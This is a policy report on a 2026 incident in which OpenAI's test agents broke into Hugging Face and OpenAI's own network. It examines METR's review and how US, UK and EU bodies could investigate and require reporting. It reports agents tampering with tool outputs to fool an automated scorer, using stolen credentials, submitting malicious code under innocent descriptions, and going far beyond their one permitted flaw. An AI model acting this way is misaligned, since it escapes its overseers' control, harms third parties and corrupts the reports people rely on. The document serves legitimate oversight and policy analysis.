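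The falsified records matter for any future investigation. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had tampered with tool calls, which are their requests for the computer to run something. In one test, an agent asked the computer to print a word and received a different one from a hidden process. Later versions of the technique let an agent appear to run one command while running another. The tampering was aimed at the automated scorer, and the reviewers found little sign that it was meant to deceive people. Every case they found was small and easy to spot, but they acknowledge that they might have missed a more skilful forgery.

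OpenAI's report seems to contradict this. It states that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors use, yet METR's reviewers found altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had provided. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use different logs from the ones METR received, but neither report explains the discrepancy. Agents could also have altered the messages on the message board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the system that held it. The reviewers think this unlikely but could not rule it out.

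The transcripts were also hard to review. There were more than a thousand, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). AI agents analysed most of them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. When an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, the first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The reviewers noticed no case in which the model lied to them, but they were not confident they would have caught one. They also argue, reasonably, that humans alone could not have carried out an inquiry of this scope in the time they had.

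### Who set the terms

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the reviewers paraphrased others. It also removed some details of how it had trained the main model. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where marked. This is useful because readers can at least see where the gaps are and know that the reviewers were free to object.

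OpenAI also commented on several drafts. In response, the reviewers corrected errors but also changed emphasis and tone, which is harder to mark in the text. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the reviewers knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from allowing outside reviews. They write that these concerns affected some judgment calls during drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

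Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object to the whole arrangement because OpenAI, with its own money and reputation at stake, chose the investigators and decided what they could see. OpenAI gave the three investigators six days and supplied the fuller data late. The investigators could not question the research model behind most of the activity because OpenAI had deactivated it. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation" because so much of it relied on AI analysis.

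The late data handicapped the reviewers, but OpenAI eventually provided a nearly complete set, after they had offered to publish without it and explain the limits. Keeping a dangerous model switched off is also easy to defend. The restrictions on scope did more lasting damage. OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July. Almost everything the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's investigation process, its plans for repair and the effectiveness of its safeguards. OpenAI added one question, about whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The reviewers found that it had, and the evidence is good, but of the seven questions this is the one most likely to draw attention away from the company.

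As a result, no outsider has published an examination of the decisions that could have stopped the intrusion. The public knows a lot about the reasoning of an agent called PHASEONE on 9 July, but has only OpenAI's account of why its staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June and restarted cyber testing on 7 July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

The reviewers praised OpenAI for giving them access and called the exercise an excellent precedent. After publication, Cotra also argued that outside investigation should not depend on companies volunteering for it. As things stand now, a developer with more to hide than OpenAI could decline to invite anyone.

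## Police, cyber agencies, AI safety institutes and regulators

A developer can refuse access to an outside reviewer but not to investigators with a search warrant. After an AI incident, most of the legal power to obtain evidence belongs to public bodies that have little experience with AI agents, while the government teams that know the models best can usually only request evidence. Very few bodies can order a developer to stop running a model, the power that matters most while an incident is under way.

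### The FBI and CISA

In the United States, a 2016 presidential directive, PPD-41, divides the federal response to a serious cyber incident between two agencies. The FBI leads the criminal investigation, which includes collecting evidence, identifying the intruder and disrupting its operations. CISA leads the work of helping the victim, which includes giving technical assistance, and it also looks for other organisations with the same weakness and warns them. The two jobs can conflict because a victim usually wants to rebuild its servers at once, while investigators want to copy them first.

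The FBI has much stronger powers. Prosecutors can obtain records with grand jury subpoenas, and a judge can authorise searches of servers and accounts. The FBI can also send a cloud company a preservation letter, which requires it to keep existing records for 90 days while the FBI seeks a court order. A prompt letter would have helped in July, when some of Hugging Face's best evidence was on Modal's machines and survived only because the intruding agents had not deleted it.

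The public does not know whether the FBI used any of these powers. In an August letter, fifteen state attorneys general named the FBI as the agency that Hugging Face alerted (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), but they relied on press reports, so the letter adds little to the Reuters story.

Ordinary detective work could easily have identified the wrong party. If the FBI had demanded to know who was behind the intruder's outside base, Modal would have named a customer whose program the AI agents had hijacked. The evidence collected by Hugging Face's own investigators contained a better clue, the name of an OpenAI server.

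Criminal law also fits human intruders better than runaway software. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires that somebody intentionally gained access without permission. An unexplained break-in looks like a crime and will support a warrant, but the intent requirement becomes an obstacle once investigators learn that nobody ordered the attack. A developer's staff may have been careless, even reckless, without intending to enter Hugging Face's network. The FBI's legal position is therefore probably strongest while the cause is unknown, and it weakens as evidence grows that an AI acted alone.

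The FBI can also disrupt an attack if a court permits it. In 2021 a federal judge in Texas let it delete hackers' hidden access points from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers without first asking the owners. That kind of operation cleans up victims' machines, but the government would need an order against the developer to stop a model from running in the developer's own data centre. No federal statute creates such an order specifically for AI models.

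CISA has limited power over private companies. It can send specialists to a company that asks for them, but its emergency directives bind only civilian federal agencies. In December 2020 it told those agencies to disconnect SolarWinds network software that Russian hackers had compromised, and it could presumably tell them to stop using an AI product. It could not have given such an order to OpenAI or Hugging Face. CISA can subpoena internet providers to find out who owns a vulnerable device, and CIRCIA also lets it subpoena companies that fail to report, but neither power would get it a developer's records of its own test.

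### CAISI and the voluntary framework

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, probably knows more about advanced models than any other part of the government. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, which is evidently its new name. In August 2024, under an earlier name, the centre signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

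In 2025 the centre's testers used that access to find two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of systems the agent could reach. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A team with these skills could also help investigate incidents, for example by running the same model under the same conditions to see whether it misbehaves again.

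The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could investigate an incident only if the developer agreed. It has no legal power to investigate, so it cannot demand logs, require staff to answer questions or order anyone to switch a model off. Its agreements with developers are voluntary and cover testing and research. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards and does not regulate.

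Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary framework that applies to models before a planned release, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A model that a company uses only internally can fall outside the framework, and an internal research model carried out most of the July intrusion. The memo recommends clarifying that the framework applies as soon as a developer starts using a model internally. This would help officials learn about such models earlier, though they would still depend on the developer's cooperation. Covino and colleagues also point out that no federal rule requires developers to report on internal models or on incidents involving them.

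CAISI itself looked unstable by November 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story also carried by PBS, describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Officials had also recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. This could help in an emergency, since a worrying test result might reach the president's advisers within hours. But the public would have reason to doubt an investigation by a body that answers to political staff, and outside experts could not check its findings if it published nothing.

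### State attorneys general and the Senate

State attorneys general were the first American officials to publicly make formal demands of OpenAI over the July intrusion. On 3 August, fifteen of them wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, asking the company to preserve eleven categories of material, including everything about how it discovered the intrusion, any earlier break-ins by its models and any internal complaints about test safety. They warned that courts could impose sanctions for failing to preserve this material if a lawsuit followed. They also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers and asked it to "immediately cease and desist" from tests that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks.

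The last request came without a court order, so OpenAI could legally have ignored it. By then, OpenAI had already stopped the test and shut down the research models.

The Alabama Attorney General's Office went further with its *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), dated 20 August, which makes sixteen requests and gave OpenAI until 10 a.m. on 14 September to answer. It orders OpenAI to identify everyone involved in the intrusion or the testing that led to it, and every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of model testing. OpenAI must also describe its safety measures for the test and hand over all documents about other unauthorised intrusions by its models.

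These requests cover most of what OpenAI kept out of METR's review. Alabama's definition of the intrusion covers any unauthorised access by OpenAI's models during July, which seems to include their attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July. Alabama also asks for everything relating to the testing that led to the intrusion, which would include documents about why responders let the evaluation continue on 27 June.

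OpenAI can withhold legally privileged documents, but it must list each one with its date, author, recipients and subject. If CrowdStrike wrote a report for OpenAI's lawyers, the attorney general might never read it but should learn that it exists. An employee must also swear that the company has searched thoroughly and has not concealed or altered anything. Documents obtained through the subpoena usually stay confidential unless a case goes to court, so Alabama may learn a great deal that is not made public.

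Alabama's power to ask OpenAI for information is more secure than its legal theory. The state is investigating whether OpenAI broke its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws, according to the attorney general's announcement of 24 August, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Priest, 2026). Such laws mainly concern how companies treat and advertise to their customers, but the July intrusion harmed another company, and the main model involved was not for sale. Alabama could answer that GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was on sale, or that OpenAI misled customers about how safely the company works, but it would have to prove this.

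Expertise is another weak point. The states' letter repeatedly treats the intruders as a single "agent", though about 700 took part, and both the letter and the subpoena take their facts from company blog posts and news stories. That was reasonable in August, before OpenAI and METR had published their reports, but it suggests that the states would need to hire specialists to understand the agents' transcripts.

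Attorneys general can ask a court to order a company to stop, and they have shown that they will sue. A coalition of states had already subpoenaed OpenAI in June over unrelated matters such as advertising and its handling of consumer and health data, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). On 14 October eight attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against the company, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*. Those suits also concern a different subject, but they rely on the same kind of law as Alabama. A court can grant a temporary order within days if the danger is plain, but preparing a persuasive case takes far longer when the defendant holds the evidence.

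In Congress, Republican senator Josh Hawley has also opened an inquiry into the intrusion, according to *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 10 September 2026). *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless". Senate committees cannot order a company to stop anything, but they can subpoena documents and question executives under oath in public, which would be the quickest way to get OpenAI's account of 27 June on the record.

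### The Cyber Safety Review Board and the air-accident model

Until January 2025 the United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board, whose only job was to learn from major cyber incidents. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021. Its members, about fifteen officials and industry experts, completed three reviews. In the best known, they examined how Chinese hackers had read the email of senior American officials in 2023 by forging login tokens with a stolen Microsoft key. They concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

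The Microsoft review suggests what such a board might add to an AI case. Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key, then found that it had no evidence for that explanation. It changed the statement months later, only after repeated questions from the board. OpenAI's first statement about the July intrusion could also have misled readers about what its staff had noticed and when. No official body publicly questioned OpenAI about that wording before its technical report came out five weeks later.

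The board could not subpoena anyone, and Congress did not enact the Biden administration's proposal to give it that power. Its members had other full-time jobs, some at companies that competed with the ones under review, so members sometimes had to recuse themselves. The Microsoft review took about seven months. In January 2025, at the start of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board's. The board had not finished its investigation of Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies, and never completed it.

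Proposals for a stronger system usually start from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman suggested a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016. In a 2021 report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Robert Knake, Adam Shostack and Tarah Wheeler examined how to adapt aviation's methods to cyber incidents.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has permanent staff, with a team on call day and night, and it can subpoena evidence. The manufacturer and the airline take part in the technical work because they know the aircraft, but the board bars their lawyers and writes the findings itself. By law, nobody may use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This rule addresses a problem that Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found through interviews, which is that lawyers discourage forensic firms from writing down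 conclusions a plaintiff could later obtain.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does not ground aircraft; that is up to a separate regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). When a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the FAA grounded similar planes the next day. The NTSB published its preliminary report a month later, finding that four bolts had apparently been missing. An AI board modeled on the NTSB would help people learn from an incident, but another body would have to make the emergency decision, and the United States has no equivalent of the FAA for AI models.

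AI incidents also differ from plane crashes in ways that make them harder to investigate. A plane crash is obvious and leaves wreckage that investigators can take into custody, whereas an AI incident may go unnoticed, and its evidence stays on the developer's servers unless somebody makes the developer copy it quickly. Many of the people qualified to interpret that evidence work for the developers or depend on them for access. The case for a standing board still holds, because the board could start with the few incidents that become public, and subpoenas and its own technical staff would overcome much of the difficulty. But it would need a right to immediate copies of logs, which matters less in aviation because aircraft carry sturdy flight recorders.

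Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, agrees that the July intrusion exposed deep flaws in how the United States oversees AI. Covino and colleagues suggest a different institution, an exchange through which the large model and cloud companies would jointly detect and disrupt hostile agents. It would be useful earlier than a review board, and might have brought together Hugging Face's server name, OpenAI's run records and the outside services' logs within hours, rather than leaving this to a chance discussion about passwords. But its members would be the companies whose models might be responsible, so it could not replace an independent investigation.

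### Britain

The United Kingdom also separates expertise from legal power. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helps organisations under attack and publishes warnings, but does not regulate them. It has promised not to share what a victim tells it in confidence with the data protection regulator without first asking for consent. The promise encourages companies to call early, but it also means that the NCSC cannot act as the regulator's investigator.

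The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's science and technology department. It has one of the largest public-sector teams testing advanced models, including their ability to hack. It gets access through voluntary arrangements with developers, since Parliament has given it no statutory powers. Neither AISI nor the National Cyber Security Centre can compel a developer to hand over evidence or stop a model. GCHQ can use surveillance powers under warrant, but these exist for intelligence work and would be an odd way to obtain a company's test records.

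If AI agents broke into a British utility, the National Crime Agency or a police force could investigate under the Computer Misuse Act and ask a court for an order to produce evidence. Investigators would usually need help from the American authorities to get records held in California. The Information Commissioner could also demand information and impose fines if the intrusion exposed personal data. AISI could help any of them understand the model if the developer or the police gave it something to study.

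### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has held the widest formal powers of any body described here since 2 August 2026. Before then, the Commission could only ask companies to cooperate. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic declined an invitation in the preceding months to discuss its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cyber agency, reportedly because the notice was too short. A Commission spokesman replied that the Commission would secure access "if needed" once its powers began.

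*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that those powers form a sequence. The office can first require the provider of a general-purpose model to supply documents and information. If these are not enough, or if its expert panel warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 of the Act applies the 3% maximum to both.

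The office can demand far more access than METR received. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), an evaluation may include the model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it. Evaluators may inspect and alter the system while they interact with the model, and may have every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. Such access would have helped greatly with the July models, since METR's reviewers never got to question the model behind most of the attack.

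The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It may do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that a first look at the evidence suggests a breach of the AI Act. The text sets no minimum notice period, so an order could in principle come very quickly. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

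It is less clear how the power would work against a model like the one in July. That model was not on the market, so a market ban would have had no effect. The regulation introduces the ban with the word "including", which leaves room for other measures, and the Commission could argue that it may order a provider to halt an internal test. The provider would probably object, and lawyers already dispute whether the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The Commission would also need some evidence of a breach before it could act. During the July intrusion, that evidence would have had to come from a company that did not yet know its own agents were responsible.

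About 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and it can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists. The panel can issue a formal alert about a model, after which the office has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre. Two weeks is reasonable for a risk that builds slowly, but the July agents took over several of Hugging Face's clusters overnight.

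The European Commission's list of panel members includes Hjalmar Wijk, who took part in METR's review. The Commission can appoint panel members directly as evaluators, so it could in principle ask Wijk to examine OpenAI again, this time with legal powers. It would first have to consider any contracts he had with AI providers in the previous 12 months. That rule is sensible, but so few people have experience of such reviews that applying it strictly could exclude some of the best candidates.

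The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model. Market surveillance authorities in the member states supervise most other AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They can demand documents and order a company to correct a dangerous system or withdraw it from their national market. If a hospital's diagnostic system injured patients in Spain, the Spanish authority would normally lead the investigation. It could ask the Scientific Panel for help, according to the introduction to the panel's founding regulation on EUR-Lex. National authorities will vary in quality, and the Commission warns that enforcement depends on governments giving them adequate resources.

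Each member state also has a computer security incident response team. These teams help organisations under attack and circulate warnings across the EU, much as CISA does in the United States. They would often be the first to hear from a European victim, but they have no power over an AI developer.

People who work with AI providers can also report possible breaches to the AI Office through a confidential channel. A developer's engineer who saw an alert like the one on 27 June, and disagreed with the decision to let the test run, could use this channel without waiting for the company to report.

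| Body | Can it compel evidence? | Does it have the expertise? | Can it order anything stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Yes, with subpoenas and warrants | Strong on intrusions, little public record on AI agents | Only with a court order |
| CISA | In narrow cases | Strong on defending networks | Only in civilian federal agencies |
| CAISI | No | Yes, but the team is tiny | No |
| State attorneys general | Yes, by subpoena | Would need outside specialists | Only through a court |
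| Senate committees | Yes, by subpoena | Would need outside specialists | No |
| Cyber Safety Review Board (until 2025) | No | Strong on cyber incidents | No |
| NCSC (UK) | No | Strong on intrusions | No |
| AISI (UK) | No | Yes | No |
| AI Office (EU) | Yes, backed by fines | Yes, with its expert panel | Yes, though its reach over internal tests is in dispute |
| Market surveillance authorities (EU) | Yes, for the systems they supervise | Varies by country | Yes, in their national market |
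| National cyber response teams (EU) | No | Strong on intrusions | No |

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission privately about the summer's incidents before going public, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI probably gave about a day's notice, because it announced its role the day after it recognised the models as its own. The notice would have been longer if OpenAI had passed on an earlier suspicion.

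Officials expected more information from both companies and left open whether they would "follow up more formally". The AI Office's powers took effect two days later. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that the EU was adding an enforcement team to the office.

The Commission's first formal step was much broader than the two incidents. By 26 August it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, which it did not name (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among those left out, which would explain why reports say they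 were sent requests in October, but the Commission has not confirmed this.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already supplied documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Once a request is formal, a company can be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer.

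Virkkunen did not name the companies in public, but said the office was asking developers of the most advanced models about outside evaluation, how they monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The Commission also wanted more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. It was still asking in October, three months after the intrusion, so the companies' private briefings and voluntary documents had evidently left much unanswered.

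Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a more cautious Commission spokesperson, who said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The two accounts are compatible, since officials can prepare a case while they read the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced proceedings.

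Opening proceedings would start the process that can end in a fine. The Commission would have to send the company its preliminary findings, give it access to the documents behind them and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. Even before proceedings begin, the regulation lets the Commission ask for more information, evaluate a model or require changes to how a company tests its models.

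## CIRCIA and other deadlines for organisations that are attacked

European officials learned of the summer's incidents because OpenAI and Anthropic told them privately. In the United States, Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022 to require companies to report attacks on critical infrastructure, rather than rely on them to volunteer the information. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is not yet in force because CISA has not published the final rule.

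### Where the rule stands

CISA published its proposed rule on 4 April 2024, and the statute gave it 18 months to issue the final version. It missed that deadline in October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) had already reported that the agency was aiming for May 2026. CISA (2026) then gave companies another chance to comment on the rule's "scope and burden" at town halls. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), a shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security disrupted the timetable, and the meetings took place in June. By July, CISA was aiming to issue the final rule in September.

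CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and it was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino. There was no sign of publication by early December. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) says the review can take up to 90 days, which would be until 30 December. The rule cannot take effect until at least 30 days after publication, according to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy. If the review takes the full 90 days, companies will have no duty to report under CIRCIA before the end of January 2027, and CISA could give them longer to prepare.

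For now, federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, as must some grid companies and major pipeline operators, though Mascellino names only the agencies. The Transportation Security Administration has required this of the pipeline operators since 2021. Most other companies can report if they wish.

The final text is not public. According to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, it is unclear how much CISA changed in response to criticism. The statute sets the two main deadlines, the duty to send updates and CISA's power to issue subpoenas. The other details below come from the 2024 proposal. Fein and colleagues expect the requirements to remain largely unchanged, though CISA may narrow some definitions.

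### Who must report, and which incidents

The proposed rule would cover any organisation in 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is too big to count as a small business in its industry. Smaller organisations would also be covered if they perform certain functions. Examples include a hospital with 100 beds, a water system serving more than 3,300 people and a school district with 1,000 students. CISA estimates that the rule could cover 316,000 organisations by 2033 and cost about $1.4 billion in total, according to Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*. Many speakers at the June meetings wanted CISA to drop the size test. Officials asked them for better wording but did not promise a change.

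The organisation would have to report an incident only if it was "substantial", meaning that it had at least one of four effects: a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability; a serious impact on safety; a disruption of the organisation's ability to do business or deliver goods and services; or unauthorised access through a compromised cloud company, hosting company or other supplier.

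Fein and colleagues summarise the last two as "significant" disruption and "significant" third-party compromise, but the proposed definition has no such qualifier. A hospital might therefore have to report if an intruder used a hacked hosting company to read a few of its files, even though the same loss would probably not count if the intruder had broken into the hospital's own systems directly. CISA presumably wants to hear about supplier compromises early because a single one can affect hundreds of organisations. The wording also helps explain why companies fear they would flood the agency with trivial reports.

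### From the first report to the last

When CISA asked for comments, several companies wanted the 72 hours to start only once they had confirmed an incident. CISA refused because it reads "reasonable belief" as a much lower threshold than confirmation. It also expects a company's staff to start checking as soon as they reasonably can, so a company could not delay the deadline by delaying its investigation. In some cases no checking is needed, such as when a company is locked out of its computers and receives a ransom demand at the same moment.

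The form would be long, but CISA would generally accept "unknown at this time" in a first report if the company gave that answer in good faith and supplied the missing information later. CISA also plans an optional field for a contact who can answer at any hour, which would matter more in an emergency than most of the required fields.

A company that pays a ransom has 24 hours to report the payment. The period starts when the money first leaves the company, even if it goes to an intermediary and reaches the criminals days later. The duty applies even when the attack was too small to report. A company that pays within the 72 hours allowed for reporting an incident can cover both the incident and the payment in a joint report.

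After the first report, the company must send updates "promptly", which CISA takes to mean without delay. It would have to supply any required information it lacked before and correct anything materially wrong. CISA's examples of material news include additional or corrected information about who carried out the attack. If Hugging Face had filed a report in July describing an unknown intruder, it would have had to file another after OpenAI's admission. The company can stop sending updates once it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved, but it must resume if it later learns something substantial.

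The company would also have to keep evidence for at least two years after its last required report, including logs, copies of malicious software, images of affected machines and any report by an outside forensic firm. This evidence could be as valuable to investigators as the notice. Some evidence could still be missing, because the duty would begin only when the company reasonably believed an incident had occurred, and the company would not have to create records it did not have.

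### Demands for information, and protection for those who report

If CISA suspected that a company had not reported a covered incident, it could send a request for information. News stories or the agency's own analysis would be sufficient grounds. If the company missed the deadline or answered inadequately, CISA's director could issue a subpoena, but no sooner than 72 hours after serving the request. The company could appeal to the director within seven days. If it still refused, the Justice Department could ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, and the court could punish disobedience as contempt.

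This procedure is too slow for an emergency, because CISA would first have to suspect an unreported incident and then wait three days before it could compel a response. The proposal sets no fine for late reports, but a company that lied in a report could be prosecuted, and a federal contractor that failed to comply could lose government business. State and local governments would have to report, but CISA could not subpoena them.

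In return, companies that reported would get strong protection. Nobody could obtain their reports under freedom-of-information laws, use them as evidence in court, or sue a company merely for filing one. With narrow exceptions, federal and state regulators could not take action against a company using information that came solely from its report. The same protection would cover drafts and emails that staff wrote only to prepare the report.

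These protections do not cover the facts of the incident. A plaintiff could still demand the server logs, and a state attorney general could still subpoena them. A company that answered CISA only after a subpoena would lose the protections, and CISA could pass the company's answers to prosecutors or regulators. The risk of losing the protections gives companies a good reason to report on time, and is probably more effective than the threat of a court case.

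The ban on regulatory use would not protect an AI developer that a victim named in its report, because it covers only the reporting company or one that paid a ransom on that company's behalf. Federal agencies could use the report to identify the source of a threat or to investigate a crime arising from the incident. They could not put the report itself before a court, but they could use it to guide their investigation.

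### When the intruder is an AI

CISA's proposal has no question about whether an AI system was involved. To establish the attacker's identity, the agency plans to ask whether the company can attribute the incident, what evidence supports the attribution and how confident the company is in it. A careful victim could use these questions to explain why it suspected an autonomous agent, but a victim that answered "unknown" would also comply.

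CISA replaced its voluntary form on 9 November. Mascellino reports that the new form records whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, and describes the intruder's behaviour using ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. An AI agent can use any of those methods, so the description would show how the intruder got in but not whether it was an AI agent or a person. CISA has not said whether it will use this form under CIRCIA.

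CISA could easily add a question about AI, because the proposal lets it require further information through its web form and Congress exempted such changes from the usual paperwork rules. The agency could ask victims whether they suspected that an AI had acted, why they thought so, and whether they had contacted a developer. It currently has no systematic way to collect these suspicions. The answers would often be wrong, at least at first, but if ten utilities reported the same suspicion in one week, CISA would have a reason to call the AI companies.

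#### Would the rule cover Hugging Face?

CISA's proposed rule would probably cover Hugging Face. As a platform that hosts models and datasets, it fits in the information technology sector, one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The small-business limit for hosting companies was about $40 million in annual revenue when CISA wrote the proposal, and outside estimates put Hugging Face above that.

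If CISA dropped the size test, whether a company had to report would depend on what it does. The criteria for technology companies do not mention hosting AI models, but they do include any company that maintains software with "direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources". Hugging Face very likely qualifies because it maintains popular open-source libraries for running models. A smaller platform that only stored other people's models might meet neither test, even if an intruder could use it to reach thousands of companies.

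The July intrusion would easily count as substantial, because the agents had administrator access and copied source code. Modal would probably not have to file a report, since the agents had not compromised its own infrastructure.

#### Can a developer be the victim of its own model?

The proposed rule would cover OpenAI because it supplies software to the federal government. It is less clear whether a company "experiences" a cyber incident when its own agents break into its own servers, as OpenAI's did in July.

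Under CIRCIA, a cyber incident is an event that, "without lawful authority", actually jeopardises an information system or the information on it. CISA adds that a substantial incident counts "regardless of cause". The definition does not require the attacker to be an outsider or a human. An employee's theft of passwords from an employer would meet it, and there is no obvious reason to treat an AI agent differently.

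A lawyer for the developer could reply that the company owned the computers, ran the agents and set them a hacking test, so it had authorised everything they did. The lawyer could also cite an exclusion for incidents that someone causes in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner. CISA evidently intended this exclusion for hired security testers.

Both replies look weak when applied to the events of July. OpenAI had told the agents to use only one specified flaw, so their attack on OpenAI's network on 19 July went well beyond their instructions. It is also doubtful that an AI agent is an "entity" acting in good faith, as the exclusion requires. The better reading is that OpenAI was a victim and would have had to report. CISA wrote the proposal in 2024, before anyone had much reason to consider this problem, and could settle it with one sentence in the final rule.

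The answer matters because OpenAI's incident began before Hugging Face's. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders discovered that the company had lost control of its internal server. It is debatable whether this was a substantial loss. If it was, and CIRCIA had been in force, OpenAI would have had to report it by the evening of 8 July, more than two days before any data left Hugging Face. CISA could not have ordered OpenAI to keep its tests switched off, but somebody outside the company would have known that its agents were breaking into servers.

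Treating the developer as a victim would also slightly widen CISA's powers. The agency could subpoena a developer that failed to report a break-in of this kind, and the evidence would include some of the agents' logs. OpenAI would still have had no duty under CIRCIA to report what its agents did to Hugging Face, because Hugging Face experienced that incident.

### Shorter deadlines in other laws

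Several laws already in force set tighter deadlines than CIRCIA. Many of them require a short warning first and an explanation weeks later.

| Rule | Clock start | First notice due | Later reports | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours | Promptly, as facts emerge | CISA |
| NIS2 (EU, essential services and digital providers) | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours | Fuller notice 72 hours after awareness, final report a month after that notice | National response team or regulator |
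| DORA (EU, financial firms) | Classification of the incident as major | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | 72 hours after the first notice, then a final report a month after the latest interim one | National financial regulator |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU, makers of digital products) | Awareness of an exploited flaw or severe incident | 24 hours | Fuller notice at 72 hours, then a final report | National response team and the EU's cyber agency |
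| CERT-In directions (India) | Noticing an incident or hearing of it | 6 hours | Further details later | CERT-In, the national response team |
| China, critical infrastructure | Discovery of a "relatively major" or worse incident | 1 hour | Within 30 days of resolving it | Sector regulator and police |
| China, most other network operators | The same | 4 hours | The same | Provincial cyberspace office |
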